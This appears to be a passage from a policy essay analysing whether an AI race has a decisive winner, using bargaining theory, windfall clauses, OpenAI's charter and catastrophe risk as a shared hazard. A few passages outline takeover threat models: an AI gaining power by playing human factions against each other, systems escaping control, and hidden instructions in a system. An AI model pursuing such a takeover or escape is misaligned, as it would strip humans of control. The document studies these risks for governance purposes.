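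Arbel and Tokson also doubt that self-improving AI would pull far ahead of its competitors. Technologies usually bring diminishing returns, and in AI each further gain has tended to require a much larger increase in computing power. The supply of chips, factories and electricity may then limit the rate of progress, and China could be strong in some of these. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat the question as open but are less doubtful about a large lead, because better algorithms might reduce the resources needed for further progress even as the returns to computing power and data fall.

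But they question whether any single advance would be enough. If successive levels of AI capability were numbered, a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A developer three months ahead would have a 15-level lead only if progress reached five levels a month. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) likewise argues that a small lead usually doesn't bring decisive power.

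### From a better model to a stronger country

If an AI system can design a superior drone, someone still has to build it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, lists what a country needs to turn a high-scoring model into military power, including minerals, factories, energy, trained engineers and the means to move equipment into battle. One country could have the best model while another had better robots and used more AI in its factories, hospitals and government offices. Bauschard therefore asks anyone who warns of a rival's lead to say what the rival could do with it, and whether the lead would last beyond the next model release.

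Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that a lead in AI is unlikely to become military dominance quickly, citing a study by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe that draws on the history of earlier general-purpose technologies. *The Manhattan Trap* similarly concedes that if AI spread gradually through the economy, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage. Such an advantage is even harder to gain over a nuclear-armed rival, because the leader would have to prevent retaliation. Arbel and Tokson note that many Chinese nuclear systems are not on networks that hackers could easily disrupt.

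But dominance might not need many factories. Members of the 2014 reading group discussed the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where Cortés and Pizarro each overthrew an empire with a few hundred of their own men. Others replied that disease killed much of the population and that local rebels did much of the fighting. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write the AI 2027 scenario, answered that an AI could find local allies too. A takeover might look like a war between human factions, with AI advising one of them.

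This is a fair reply to the argument from factories, but it weakens the idea of a national prize, because an AI that gained power by playing factions against each other might not share that power with the country that built it.

### Rivals who act before the race ends

If second place meant permanent subjection, countries that expected to lose would have strong reasons to interfere. They could sabotage, hack or bomb the leader's data centers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that governments in an AI race would consider all of these, and that such attacks could halt development in a particular data center almost at once. The more convincing the leader's claim to be near a decisive advantage, the more its rivals would have to gain by acting early.

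Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 that this threat could keep the peace, an idea they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Each country would refrain from a bid for superintelligence because it expected the others to disable the project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could delay such a bid but not prevent it permanently. Better chips and algorithms would keep reducing the hardware a project needs, until it no longer had to use a few large, visible data centers. A leader might also use AI to repair its software so thoroughly that only missiles would work against it.

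*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that a government would attack a rival over its AI research. Many leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the paper adds that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that visible signs of runaway progress would make an attack more likely. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war.

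They argue that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes the United States could reach superintelligence without China striking first, and could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable consequences. Arbel and Tokson similarly argue that a lasting military victory would require the winner to disable or subjugate its rival, writing that "short of preemptive conquest of a peaceful competitor, there is no finish line". This is a reason not to call the outcome a victory, but it does not show that nobody could or would attempt such a conquest.

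### Who would hold the prize

A country has a decisive AI advantage only if it controls the system that provides it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the rapid self-improvement needed for a large lead would also make the system harder to control, so the route most likely to produce a decisive advantage is also the one most likely to leave no human in control of it. Rendall and colleagues add that even a controllable system could create a dictator at home. A company, a president or a small group inside the government might hold the power that the public expected the nation to gain.

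Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express their doubts as payoffs for two countries. The left column represents the view that countries should race. The middle column lowers the payoff when both race, because of the dangers. The right column also lowers the payoff for racing alone, because a decisive advantage may not follow. When only one country races, its payoff is listed first.

| | The case for racing | Greater danger | A doubtful prize |
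|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| One races, one holds back | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the better choice whatever the other side does. That is true in the strict sense, because a country gets 3 from either racing or restraint if its rival holds back. But if the rival races, the country gets 1 from racing and 0 from restraint, so a country that was even slightly unsure that its rival would hold back would race.

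The payoff for racing alone would have to fall below 3 for restraint to be the better response to restraint, and the game would then be a stag hunt. The numbers represent only how each side ranks the outcomes. There is a case for lowering that payoff further, because a lone racer could also lose control of its system and the table doesn't account for this risk.

### How close the leaders are

Leads at the frontier have become short. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, the longest lead since then was OpenAI's o1's, at a little over three months.

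In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, 161 to 160. Epoch's own table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. Its uncertainty ranges for both models run from about 158 to 170, so a difference this small is weak evidence of which is better.

On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, gave it a score of 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Five points is more than four months of progress at the trend of 14 points a year. About a week later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. OpenAI could hardly have copied a new model in a week, so the two companies had probably been working at a similar level for months, and Anthropic briefly looked ahead because it released its model first.

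The index also covers only part of what would matter in a race for power. It combines test scores, and a model can do well on tests without being able to do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A public ranking also leaves out a company's best unreleased system.

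Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail by some months. On June 16, 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which scores 152.7 on Epoch's table. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.4 seven months earlier. A similar comparison for Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April, gives a lag of five to six and a half months. These figures are rough because the scores are uncertain.

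The gap in ability can grow even when the lag in months stays the same, as in the example of the two developers. When GLM-5.2 came out, it was between eight and nine points below the best models. Over the next five months, the top score rose by 13 points, nearly a year's progress on the earlier trend. An open model seven months behind in November would have been further below the leaders than GLM-5.2 was in June, even though its makers had fallen no further behind in time.

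### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The strongest evidence for acceleration comes from METR, an AI evaluation group that spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports that scores on an internal index have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, at about 29 points a year, up from 15. The 95 percent confidence interval for that ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

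METR judged that faster growth in computing power could not explain the speedup, but the public version of its report omits the evidence. It guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the extra speed, and stressed that this figure was very uncertain. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so on this estimate AI's help alone makes progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as before.

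In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Google DeepMind gave a different account in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company had seen no significant acceleration in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In late November, however, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

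The companies may be measuring different things, or AI may be helping one more than the other. If only Anthropic had accelerated, its models should be improving faster than everyone else's, but OpenAI roughly matched Anthropic's latest release. Either OpenAI is accelerating too, or the extra speed has not yet given Anthropic a publicly visible lead.

An acceleration also does not prove that AI caused it. The best score on Epoch AI's index had already begun to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Epoch notes that this roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. A new method can speed up the whole field without starting a cycle in which each system builds a better one.

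The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, treats the METR study as a turning point. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. They roughly define this milestone as the point when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI, even if those humans were the best in the world. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

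Their simpler methods, which mostly extend recent trends, give arrival dates for the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. A more detailed model that also includes the effect of further automation gives a median of February 2027.

These forecasters first overestimated the pace of AI progress and later underestimated it. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they raised to about 75 percent in July. In August, even in their most aggressive forecast, they gave less than a 4 percent chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November. Their new dates depend more on the METR study than on any other evidence, so the dates could change again if the study's estimate proves wrong.

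Even if the dates are right, it is unclear who would benefit. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company soon built a superhuman AI researcher, China could probably steal the training methods, and perhaps the model itself. Progress would then be very fast, but the first company would not have a secure lead.

### What a close race leaves open

The short leads of 2026 show that no company has a lasting technical lead in public models, but they don't rule out a decisive prize later. Two inventors can stay level throughout a patent race, and one of them still gets the whole patent. GPT-4's year in the lead didn't make OpenAI dominant, because progress was slow enough for competitors to catch up before the lead brought much power. If research becomes ten times as fast, a three-month lead could matter more than that year did.

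If the leading developers reach fully automated research within weeks of one another, the first would have only weeks to use its superiority before the next caught up. To win lasting dominance, it would have to act almost at once, with a barely tested system and while its rivals could still respond. A developer would have more room to act if it had a year's lead or if its rivals did not know how far ahead it was.

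The lag between the leader and its followers once AI does most of the research is therefore the evidence to watch. If that lag, measured in months, grew, it would support the case for a decisive prize. So would a widening gap between the systems companies use internally and those they release, because competitors could then copy less. If followers kept pace after the leader had automated its research, the prize would look more like commercial leadership.

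So far, some companies lead commercially, but competitors can share that leadership, and no one has gained a lasting technical lead. A leader could become dominant, but only if research accelerates a great deal, the leader keeps control of its systems, and rivals fail to copy, sabotage or resist those systems in time. The third premise of the argument against the fishing and oil precedents is therefore a conjecture about a later stage of the race.

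Even an unlikely prize can shape what governments do now. Suppose a government sees only a 10 percent chance that a decisive prize exists, but would count falling under a rival's control as a loss of 1,000. Its expected loss from staying out is 100, so it would accept a loss of 20 to race if racing were sure to prevent that outcome. It would stay out if it believed that racing added more than eight percentage points to the risk of an equally bad catastrophe, because that would add more than 80 to its expected loss. Doubt about the prize is therefore not enough to stop this government from racing, but doubt combined with a serious fear of accidents might be.

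Believing that a decisive advantage can be won can also start a race for it. Arbel and Tokson argue that treating AI as a race can set off a security dilemma. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that traces claims of such an effort almost entirely to people and organizations connected with the United States. China could be hiding its intentions, but if it is not racing, American efforts to win could persuade it to start.

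## Can a prize that goes to one winner be shared?

If only one developer or country can win a decisive AI advantage, the rivals could still agree in advance on who gets it and what the others receive in return. Two heirs to a house often make a similar deal, in which one keeps the house and pays the other for half. The fourth premise of the argument against the fishing and oil precedents is that such a deal would fail in an AI race because nobody could force the winner to compensate the others.

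People call a prize indivisible for different reasons. Some prizes, such as first place in a race, cannot be divided. Others, such as a banknote, lose their value when divided. Sometimes the parties could divide a prize but refuse to. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, cites Hassner's research on sacred places, which people often see as inherently indivisible. Hassner also found that disputed land comes to look more indivisible the longer the dispute lasts.

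An AI race may involve all of these. Only one developer can be the first to fully automate AI research. Two countries with equally powerful systems might dominate everyone else but not each other. And some governments would reject any deal that gave a hostile state even a small share of the prize.

### Payments, turns and lotteries

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when both would be better off settling beforehand and avoiding the losses of war. One possible answer is that the prize is indivisible, but Fearon finds this unconvincing in most cases because states have ways around it. One state can pay the other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. They can also take turns, or they can draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to share out construction contracts.

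The Franco-Prussian war began with a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne. The two candidates could in principle have alternated, with three years for one and one for the other, but Fearon notes that this would have broken too many conventions to be workable in domestic politics. Taking turns would work even less well for a decisive AI advantage, because whoever went first could refuse to give it up.

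Fearon illustrates the gains from a deal with an example in which two rivals want a prize worth 100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them 20 and gives each an even chance of winning. Fighting is therefore worth 30 to each (half of 100, minus 20). The table compares this with some peaceful ways of deciding who gets a prize that they cannot divide.

| | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
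| They fight | 30 | 30 |
| They toss a coin for the prize | 50 | 50 |
| A takes the prize and pays B 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A takes the prize and pays B 35 | 65 | 35 |

Any payment between 30 and 70 leaves both better off than fighting. More generally, suppose A would win a fight with probability p, and the fight would cost A a fraction c₁ of the prize's value and its rival a fraction c₂. If neither side likes gambling for its own sake, both prefer any deal that gives A a share between p − c₁ and p + c₂ to fighting. Such a share always exists because fighting always costs something.

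Rivals may fail to find a division they both prefer to fighting if they disagree about who would win. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each rival, certain of victory, values a fight at 80 after subtracting what it would lose by fighting. No division of 100 can give both of them 80. Fearon argues that fully rational rivals could disagree like this only if each knew something the other did not. They could try to share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms. AI developers do much of their work in private, so they could face this problem even if the prize were easy to divide.

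Powell argues that a commitment problem, not indivisibility, explains fighting. If A would win a fight with probability p and fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize, A expects p(1 − d) from a fight but the full p from a lottery with the same odds. B gains in the same way, so both prefer the lottery even when the prize cannot be divided. The commitment problem stops them from using it, because one side may refuse to accept the result. Powell compares this to arbitration, which is cheaper than going to court but useless if the loser can ignore the ruling and sue anyway.

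In the example, the coin toss can fail as soon as the coin lands, because the loser then has nothing, while a fight is still worth 30. The side payment has the opposite weakness, because it depends on the winner keeping the agreement.

### When the winner can refuse to pay

Suppose that holding the prize would make A strong enough to win any later fight with certainty and without losses. Before the contest, A promises to give B 50 afterwards. Once A has the prize, it can keep all 100, and B can't stop it. B foresees this, so it ignores the promise and fights now for an expected 30. A can also expect only 30 instead of 50, even if it meant to keep its promise.

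A could solve this by paying in advance, but only if it already had at least 30. An AI company cannot pay out a large share of its future profits today, because those profits would be far greater than everything it now owns. It might try to borrow the money, but its lenders would then run the same risk as B.

A deal is possible when the advantage is smaller. Suppose a later fight would still cost each side 20, but A would be more likely to win it. A will keep its promise only if paying leaves it at least as well off as fighting.

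| A's chance of winning a later fight | What that fight is worth to A | Largest payment A would rather make than fight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 70 |
| 70% | 50 | 50 |
| 90% | 70 | 30 |
| 100% | 80 | 20 |

B needs at least 30 to give up fighting today. The deal therefore becomes impossible once A's later chance of winning exceeds 90 percent. At that point, the value of fighting to A has risen by 40, which is exactly what the two sides together save by not fighting. Powell derives this rule in general. If V is the value of the prize, F₁ and F₂ are what A and B could each secure by fighting now, and F₁′ is what A could secure later, then, leaving aside any discount for delay, bargaining breaks down when

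F₁′ − F₁ > V − (F₁ + F₂)

The left side is the shift in power, and the right side is the saving from peace. Powell uses the same rule to explain wars that states fight to keep a rival from growing stronger, surprise attacks, and disputes over things that strengthen whoever holds them, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. A decisive AI advantage would be an extreme case of the last kind, because a country that conceded it would be weaker in every later negotiation.

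The rule also shows where the fourth premise is weak. If A's power grows slowly, or B keeps some means of hurting A, then A may have enough reason to pay even if no one else enforces the deal. If the rivals are companies in the same country, its courts can force the winner to pay, as long as the state remains stronger than the company. The premise is most convincing for states racing towards a large and sudden lead.

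### Income

The winner of an AI race might gain income from its systems, access to them, and control over what the most powerful one does. A deal could share any of these without the others.

Income is the easiest part of the prize to share. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that AI companies commit to donating a significant part of any profits so large that they would be impossible without an economically transformative breakthrough. The companies would commit before any of them had a serious prospect of such profits. In the version that *Democratising AI* (2023) describes, the commitment is binding and applies once a company's yearly profits exceed a substantial fraction of the world's economic output. Companies that do not know who will win have less reason to haggle over the terms, as was true of the Wyoming oil companies that agreed on shares before they explored.

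A pledge to share income can also make the race less intense. In a Tullock contest, two equal companies competing for 100 each spend 25. The table shows what happens if they agree beforehand to give away part of the prize and everyone believes they will.

| | Spending per company | Expected profit per company | Public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner keeps everything | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| The winner gives half to the public | 12.5 | 12.5 | 50 |
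| The winner gives a quarter to the loser | 12.5 | 37.5 | 0 |

Both pledges halve the spending because they reduce the gap between winning and losing from 100 to 50. But the pledge to donate to the public leaves the companies poorer than racing without a pledge would, so they need another reason to agree to it. The danger of the race may be one. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a race in which competition pushes companies to deploy AI before it is safe. In the model, companies benefit from joining a windfall clause under a wide range of conditions, and they join more often when the competition is more dangerous. They rarely want to leave, even after they learn how capable their rivals are.

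OpenAI's history is less encouraging. The company used to cap its investors' returns, with any profits above the cap going to the nonprofit that governed it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described the cap as a way to share the benefits and keep the company from being tempted into a dangerous deployment. But OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025, before it had earned any profits above it.

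The nonprofit instead received 26 percent of the shares, worth about $130 billion, and a right to more if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the original plan, warns in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that this right could lead the nonprofit to favor speed over caution. Because OpenAI was still subject to the law, the attorneys general of California and Delaware were able to win 20 concessions before they agreed not to object.

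Companies can also share income with rivals by owning part of one another. Microsoft, which sells its own AI products, owns 27 percent of OpenAI's stock, according to Fortune (2026), so it would gain something if OpenAI won. For both rivals to race less hard, each would need a large stake in the other, and competition authorities might object. If the rivals are in different countries, either government could also confiscate the foreign-owned shares once it no longer feared retaliation.

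### Access

A shareholder can receive income from an AI system without having any right to use it. For years, under Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Microsoft could then have owned more than a quarter of OpenAI with no right to sell that technology. Willison (2026) traced the history of this clause and reported that it appeared to end in April 2026.

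Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, compares AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*). He wants to share access to the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. Software suits this well because a developer with enough chips can serve one more user without taking the system away from the rest.

A developer that offers access over the internet can withdraw it, or keep a stronger system for itself. It could instead give rivals their own copy of the system, which is harder to take back but which they could turn into a weapon. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that sharing AI technology between states may reduce a rival's suspicion but tends to increase its ability to attack. He adds that rewards for restraint work best when they continue over time and depend on good behavior.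 A follower could therefore rely on access more safely if it supplied something the leader kept needing, such as chips or minerals.

### Control

Control over a dominant system is harder to share than its income or access to it, because whoever has control can stop sharing both. The parties could try to share control by voting, keeping their chip holdings balanced, or designing the system to carry out their agreement.

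Unlike income from shares, control is not proportional to the votes a country holds. If two countries hold 51 and 49 percent of the votes and a majority decides, the first country has all the control. If three countries hold 49, 49 and 2 percent, any two of them form a majority, so the smallest has as much voting power as either of the others. Requiring unanimity protects everyone but lets any member block a decision, even in an emergency.

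OpenAI's structure shows how elaborate rules for shared control can become. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors. Shareholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but those other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release. Yet Not For Private Gain found that, with one exception, the same people sat on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company and had to remember which role they were acting in.

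These rules bind OpenAI's managers because a court can enforce them. When an oil field is run as one unit, its owners rely on courts in the same way. But if one of several countries physically held a dominant AI system, its officials could keep running the system after losing a vote.

A balance of chips would avoid this by letting each country run its own system without another's permission, and no country could easily overpower the rest. However, better algorithms could still put one country ahead, and a small, secret lead that grew quickly would be the sudden shift in power that breaks Powell's bargains. If three countries held equal shares, any two could also join forces against the third.

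Countries might reassure one another by leaving their data centers open to attack, so that each could punish another for cheating. Mueller lists this as an option for the United States but notes that the American AI industry is so large, spread out and privately owned that making it vulnerable enough would be difficult.

The parties might instead design the system to carry out the agreed division. In the example, the system that made A powerful would also pay B its 50, whether or not A wanted it to. This would address the commitment problem directly, because B would not have to rely on A's promise.

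But B would need to be sure that the system contained no hidden instructions and that A could not retrain or replace it. Nobody can yet inspect an advanced AI system and confirm how it will act in every situation. If the parties built a system that neither could change, they would both give up control over it, including the ability to correct a mistake in the agreement.

The parties could also agree that nobody will build a dominant system. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI laboratories to agree on such limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability. The parties would then have no dominant system to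 fight over, but each would still need to know that the others were not secretly building one.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI once promised to leave the race under certain conditions without asking for a share of the prize. Its charter, first published in 2018, says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

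A company that only wants someone to build AGI safely, for everyone's benefit, loses little by coming second. The winner does not have to promise it anything, so there is no promise for the winner to break. But a company that helped a rival win would rely heavily on its judgment of the rival's character, because it would be increasing the rival's lead and giving up its own means of responding if the rival later changed.

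The promise still exists, but its legal force is weak. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general allowed OpenAI to reorganize its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. One condition was that the new company use the charter's principles to carry out its mission (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Not For Private Gain welcomed this as a renewal of the promise to stop and assist, but added that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

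In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out new commitments that leave out the promise. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious problems before going further. This is a weaker commitment, because OpenAI could cooperate for a while and then resume competing. Desmarais concludes that the company will no longer step aside. But the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company had not openly withdrawn the promise.

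Even a binding promise would be hard to apply in a close race, because several developers might each have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, with none clearly ahead. OpenAI would also have to judge whether a competitor shared its values, and it would have a great deal to lose by saying yes.

### The "AI cartel"

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel". Its members would set common standards that make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, rather than divide up markets or fix prices as commercial cartels usually do. Rivals could then see what the others were building and might agree to limit some of it.

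Members of the cartel might put digital marks in their military systems, run them on special chips or develop them on isolated networks. They would also audit one another. Countries outside the cartel would have to adopt the same standards to receive advanced military AI or promises of protection from its members. Companies might join to keep access to valuable markets, charge governments higher prices, or get public help with compliance costs.

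The nearest precedent is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their exports of civilian nuclear technology and place stricter rules on outsiders. It barred India from sensitive technology until 2008, when India won a disputed exemption. The group showed that competitors can cooperate to protect both a market and their security without having to share control of their own nuclear weapons.

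The AI cartel would likewise share rules, technology and markets, but not control over a dominant system. Vaynman and Volpe state that it could work only if reaching AGI first did not give any state a massive advantage that it could use to eliminate its adversaries. Any secret lead would also have to be short, and states would have to gain little from cheating. They think these conditions are realistic because they expect the major powers to reach each milestone at about the same time. Their proposal is therefore a way to manage an AI race that has no decisive prize. If such a prize existed, members would have a strong reason to break out of the cartel and try to win it.

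A cartel could also harm outsiders. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that some rules presented as responsible behavior could protect the leading companies from new competitors. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September 2026 over an alleged agreement to slow AI. They sued under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, and their complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an exemption from antitrust law, while Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. A cartel that included governments could obtain such an exemption more easily.

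### Does a very large prize make sharing easier?

If AI made the world vastly richer, a small fraction of the gains might satisfy everyone. Suppose a country starts with wealth of 1 and values each doubling of its wealth equally. The table shows the certain payment it would value as much as an even chance of winning the whole prize, ignoring the costs of the contest.

| Size of the prize | Certain payment of equal value | Payment as a share of the prize |
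|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 99 | 9 | 9% |
| 9,999 | 99 | 1% |

With the largest prize, two rivals would each accept about 1 percent of it instead of an even chance at all of it, leaving 98 percent to bargain over. The winner could also give the loser 99 and still keep 9,900, so even a slight wish to keep its word might be enough to make it share. This is a serious argument against the fourth premise because it does not require anyone to force the winner to share.

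However, the table counts only wealth. act65 suggests that people expect the first AGI to bring its owner lasting security from rivals as well as most of the value that automation creates, and that they fear becoming permanently irrelevant if somebody else gets it. A larger total creates more wealth to share, but there is still only one first place, and the loser doesn't automatically become more secure. In the last row, if two countries started out equal, the one that accepted 99 would be a hundred times as rich as before but would face a rival 99 times as rich as itself, which could dominate it much more easily than before the deal.

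The argument therefore works better for companies and investors, who mostly want money, than for governments that fear a rival's power. These governments would first want something they could keep without the winner's permission, such as a secure nuclear deterrent or enough chips to run their own AI. With that protection, they could treat the rest of the negotiation as a dispute about money, where a bigger prize does help.

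## What an AI race uses up: catastrophe risk as a shared stock

Rivals that cannot agree on how to share a decisive AI advantage still have a common interest in avoiding a catastrophe, which could destroy the prize and all the competitors. If rushing uses up a shared margin of safety, an AI race may be a depletion race after all.

The margin that an AI race uses up could be the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, the time left for safety research, or the public's trust in AI. To count as a common-pool resource, it would have to be rival, meaning that one developer's use leaves less for the others, and it would have to be hard to fence off.

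### The chance of avoiding a catastrophe

Suppose a government will accept at most a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from AI development. If one developer's work carries a 6 percent chance, the others together have only a little over 4 percent left. The only way to stop a developer from adding to the risk is to restrict its work. In these two respects, the acceptable risk resembles a common-pool resource.

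This assumes that each developer's risk adds to the total, which may not be true. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models rivals who each decide how tightly to restrict a new technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger and more likely to win, but a catastrophe follows if anyone loosens them past a critical level that nobody knows in advance. The risk therefore depends only on the least careful developer, and a rival can loosen its restrictions just as far without adding any danger.

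Polborn compares this with the fear in 1942 that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If one bomb of a given size did not ignite it, a second bomb of the same size would not either. In such a case, restraint is a public good that depends on the weakest contribution, just as a sea wall protects only as well as its lowest point.

AI probably lies somewhere between these cases. Two developers that train similar systems by similar methods may build in the same hidden flaw, in which case the second adds little new danger. But each also has its own staff and security, and can make its own mistakes.

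Unlike a fish stock, which survives while the boats stay in harbour, a safety margin may shrink even if every developer waits, because the AI systems already in use can do harm. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites a result by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner that faster technological development can lower total risk when staying at the current level of technology is itself dangerous. Whether faster development uses up the safety margin therefore depends on what people would do with the extra time if development were slower.

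### Time for safety research

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues for joint safety research, quoting the concern in OpenAI's charter about AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Time for safety research is a public good, and it is non-rival because every laboratory and university can use the same month. But the first developer to build a system that escapes control ends that time for everyone.

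Some of this stock is also private, because a leader can slow down until its rivals draw level. Carl Shulman, who writes about AI risk, calls this room to slow down "slack" in a comment on Sharpe's (2025) essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*. Shulman argues that a closer race between countries leaves less slack for making AI safe. If the United States paused alone and early, it would use up its lead before the most dangerous stage, when it would most need the time.

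Another commenter, Larks, replied that China might pull far enough ahead to have plenty of slack itself, might feel less rushed and pause too, or might slow down because it had been copying the Americans. Shulman agreed that these were possible but still expected the gap to close. If Shulman is right, a leader cannot save its spare months for later.

### Public trust

According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), AI companies also share a reputation, and an "AI Three Mile Island", named after the 1979 accident at an American nuclear power plant, could devastate the whole sector. Trust is more like a fish stock than time is, because one company's accident leaves less trust for the rest, a careful company cannot easily prevent a careless one's accident, and trust can grow back.

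Companies that lost the public's trust would probably face stricter rules and fewer customers, which would slow them down, much as boats leave a fishery once fish become scarce. Running out of trust could therefore be bad for the industry but good for everyone's safety, if the accident that caused the loss was small enough to recover from. Trust is a plausible shared stock, but it isn't the one people fear losing most.

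### A stock or a public bad

In the strict sense, an AI race is a prize race that produces a public bad, the risk of catastrophe. A public bad is something harmful that people cannot escape and that harms one person no less because it also harms others. Halibut crews want the fish they use up, but an AI developer gains nothing from using up the safety margin before its rivals do. It hurries to win the prize, and the danger is a by-product, as deaths at sea were in the race for halibut.

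Restraint is therefore less futile for AI developers than it was for halibut crews. A crew that stayed in harbour saved almost no fish, because the rest of the fleet would still catch the limit. When a developer slows down, it removes some danger, and its rivals don't automatically add that danger back, because there is no fixed total to reach. They may speed up or slow down in response, depending on how the prize rewards a lead.

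A limit can turn a public bad into something people want shares of. Nobody wants a share of a warmer climate, but once a government caps carbon emissions, permits to emit become valuable, and every permit used leaves one fewer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a similar proposal by the AI Futures Project to cap the existential risk that each frontier company may create in a month, for example at 1 percent, with outside assessors judging the level.

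Each company would then have an allowance to use up. But a monthly cap for each company doesn't limit the total risk. If three companies each used the full 1 percent each month for 18 months, and their risks were independent, the overall chance of catastrophe would be about 42 percent. A fourth company would raise it to about 52 percent. To create a stock like the yearly halibut catch, a regulator would have to limit the total and divide it among the companies, and all of them would have to accept the assessors' estimates.

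### A race with a shared danger

Fishing and AI share an externality. An owner with one of n equal fleets counts only 1/n of the damage an extra boat does to everyone's catches. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies similar reasoning to the danger from AI and adds a contest for a prize, to estimate how much the externality and the contest each contribute to the speed of the race.

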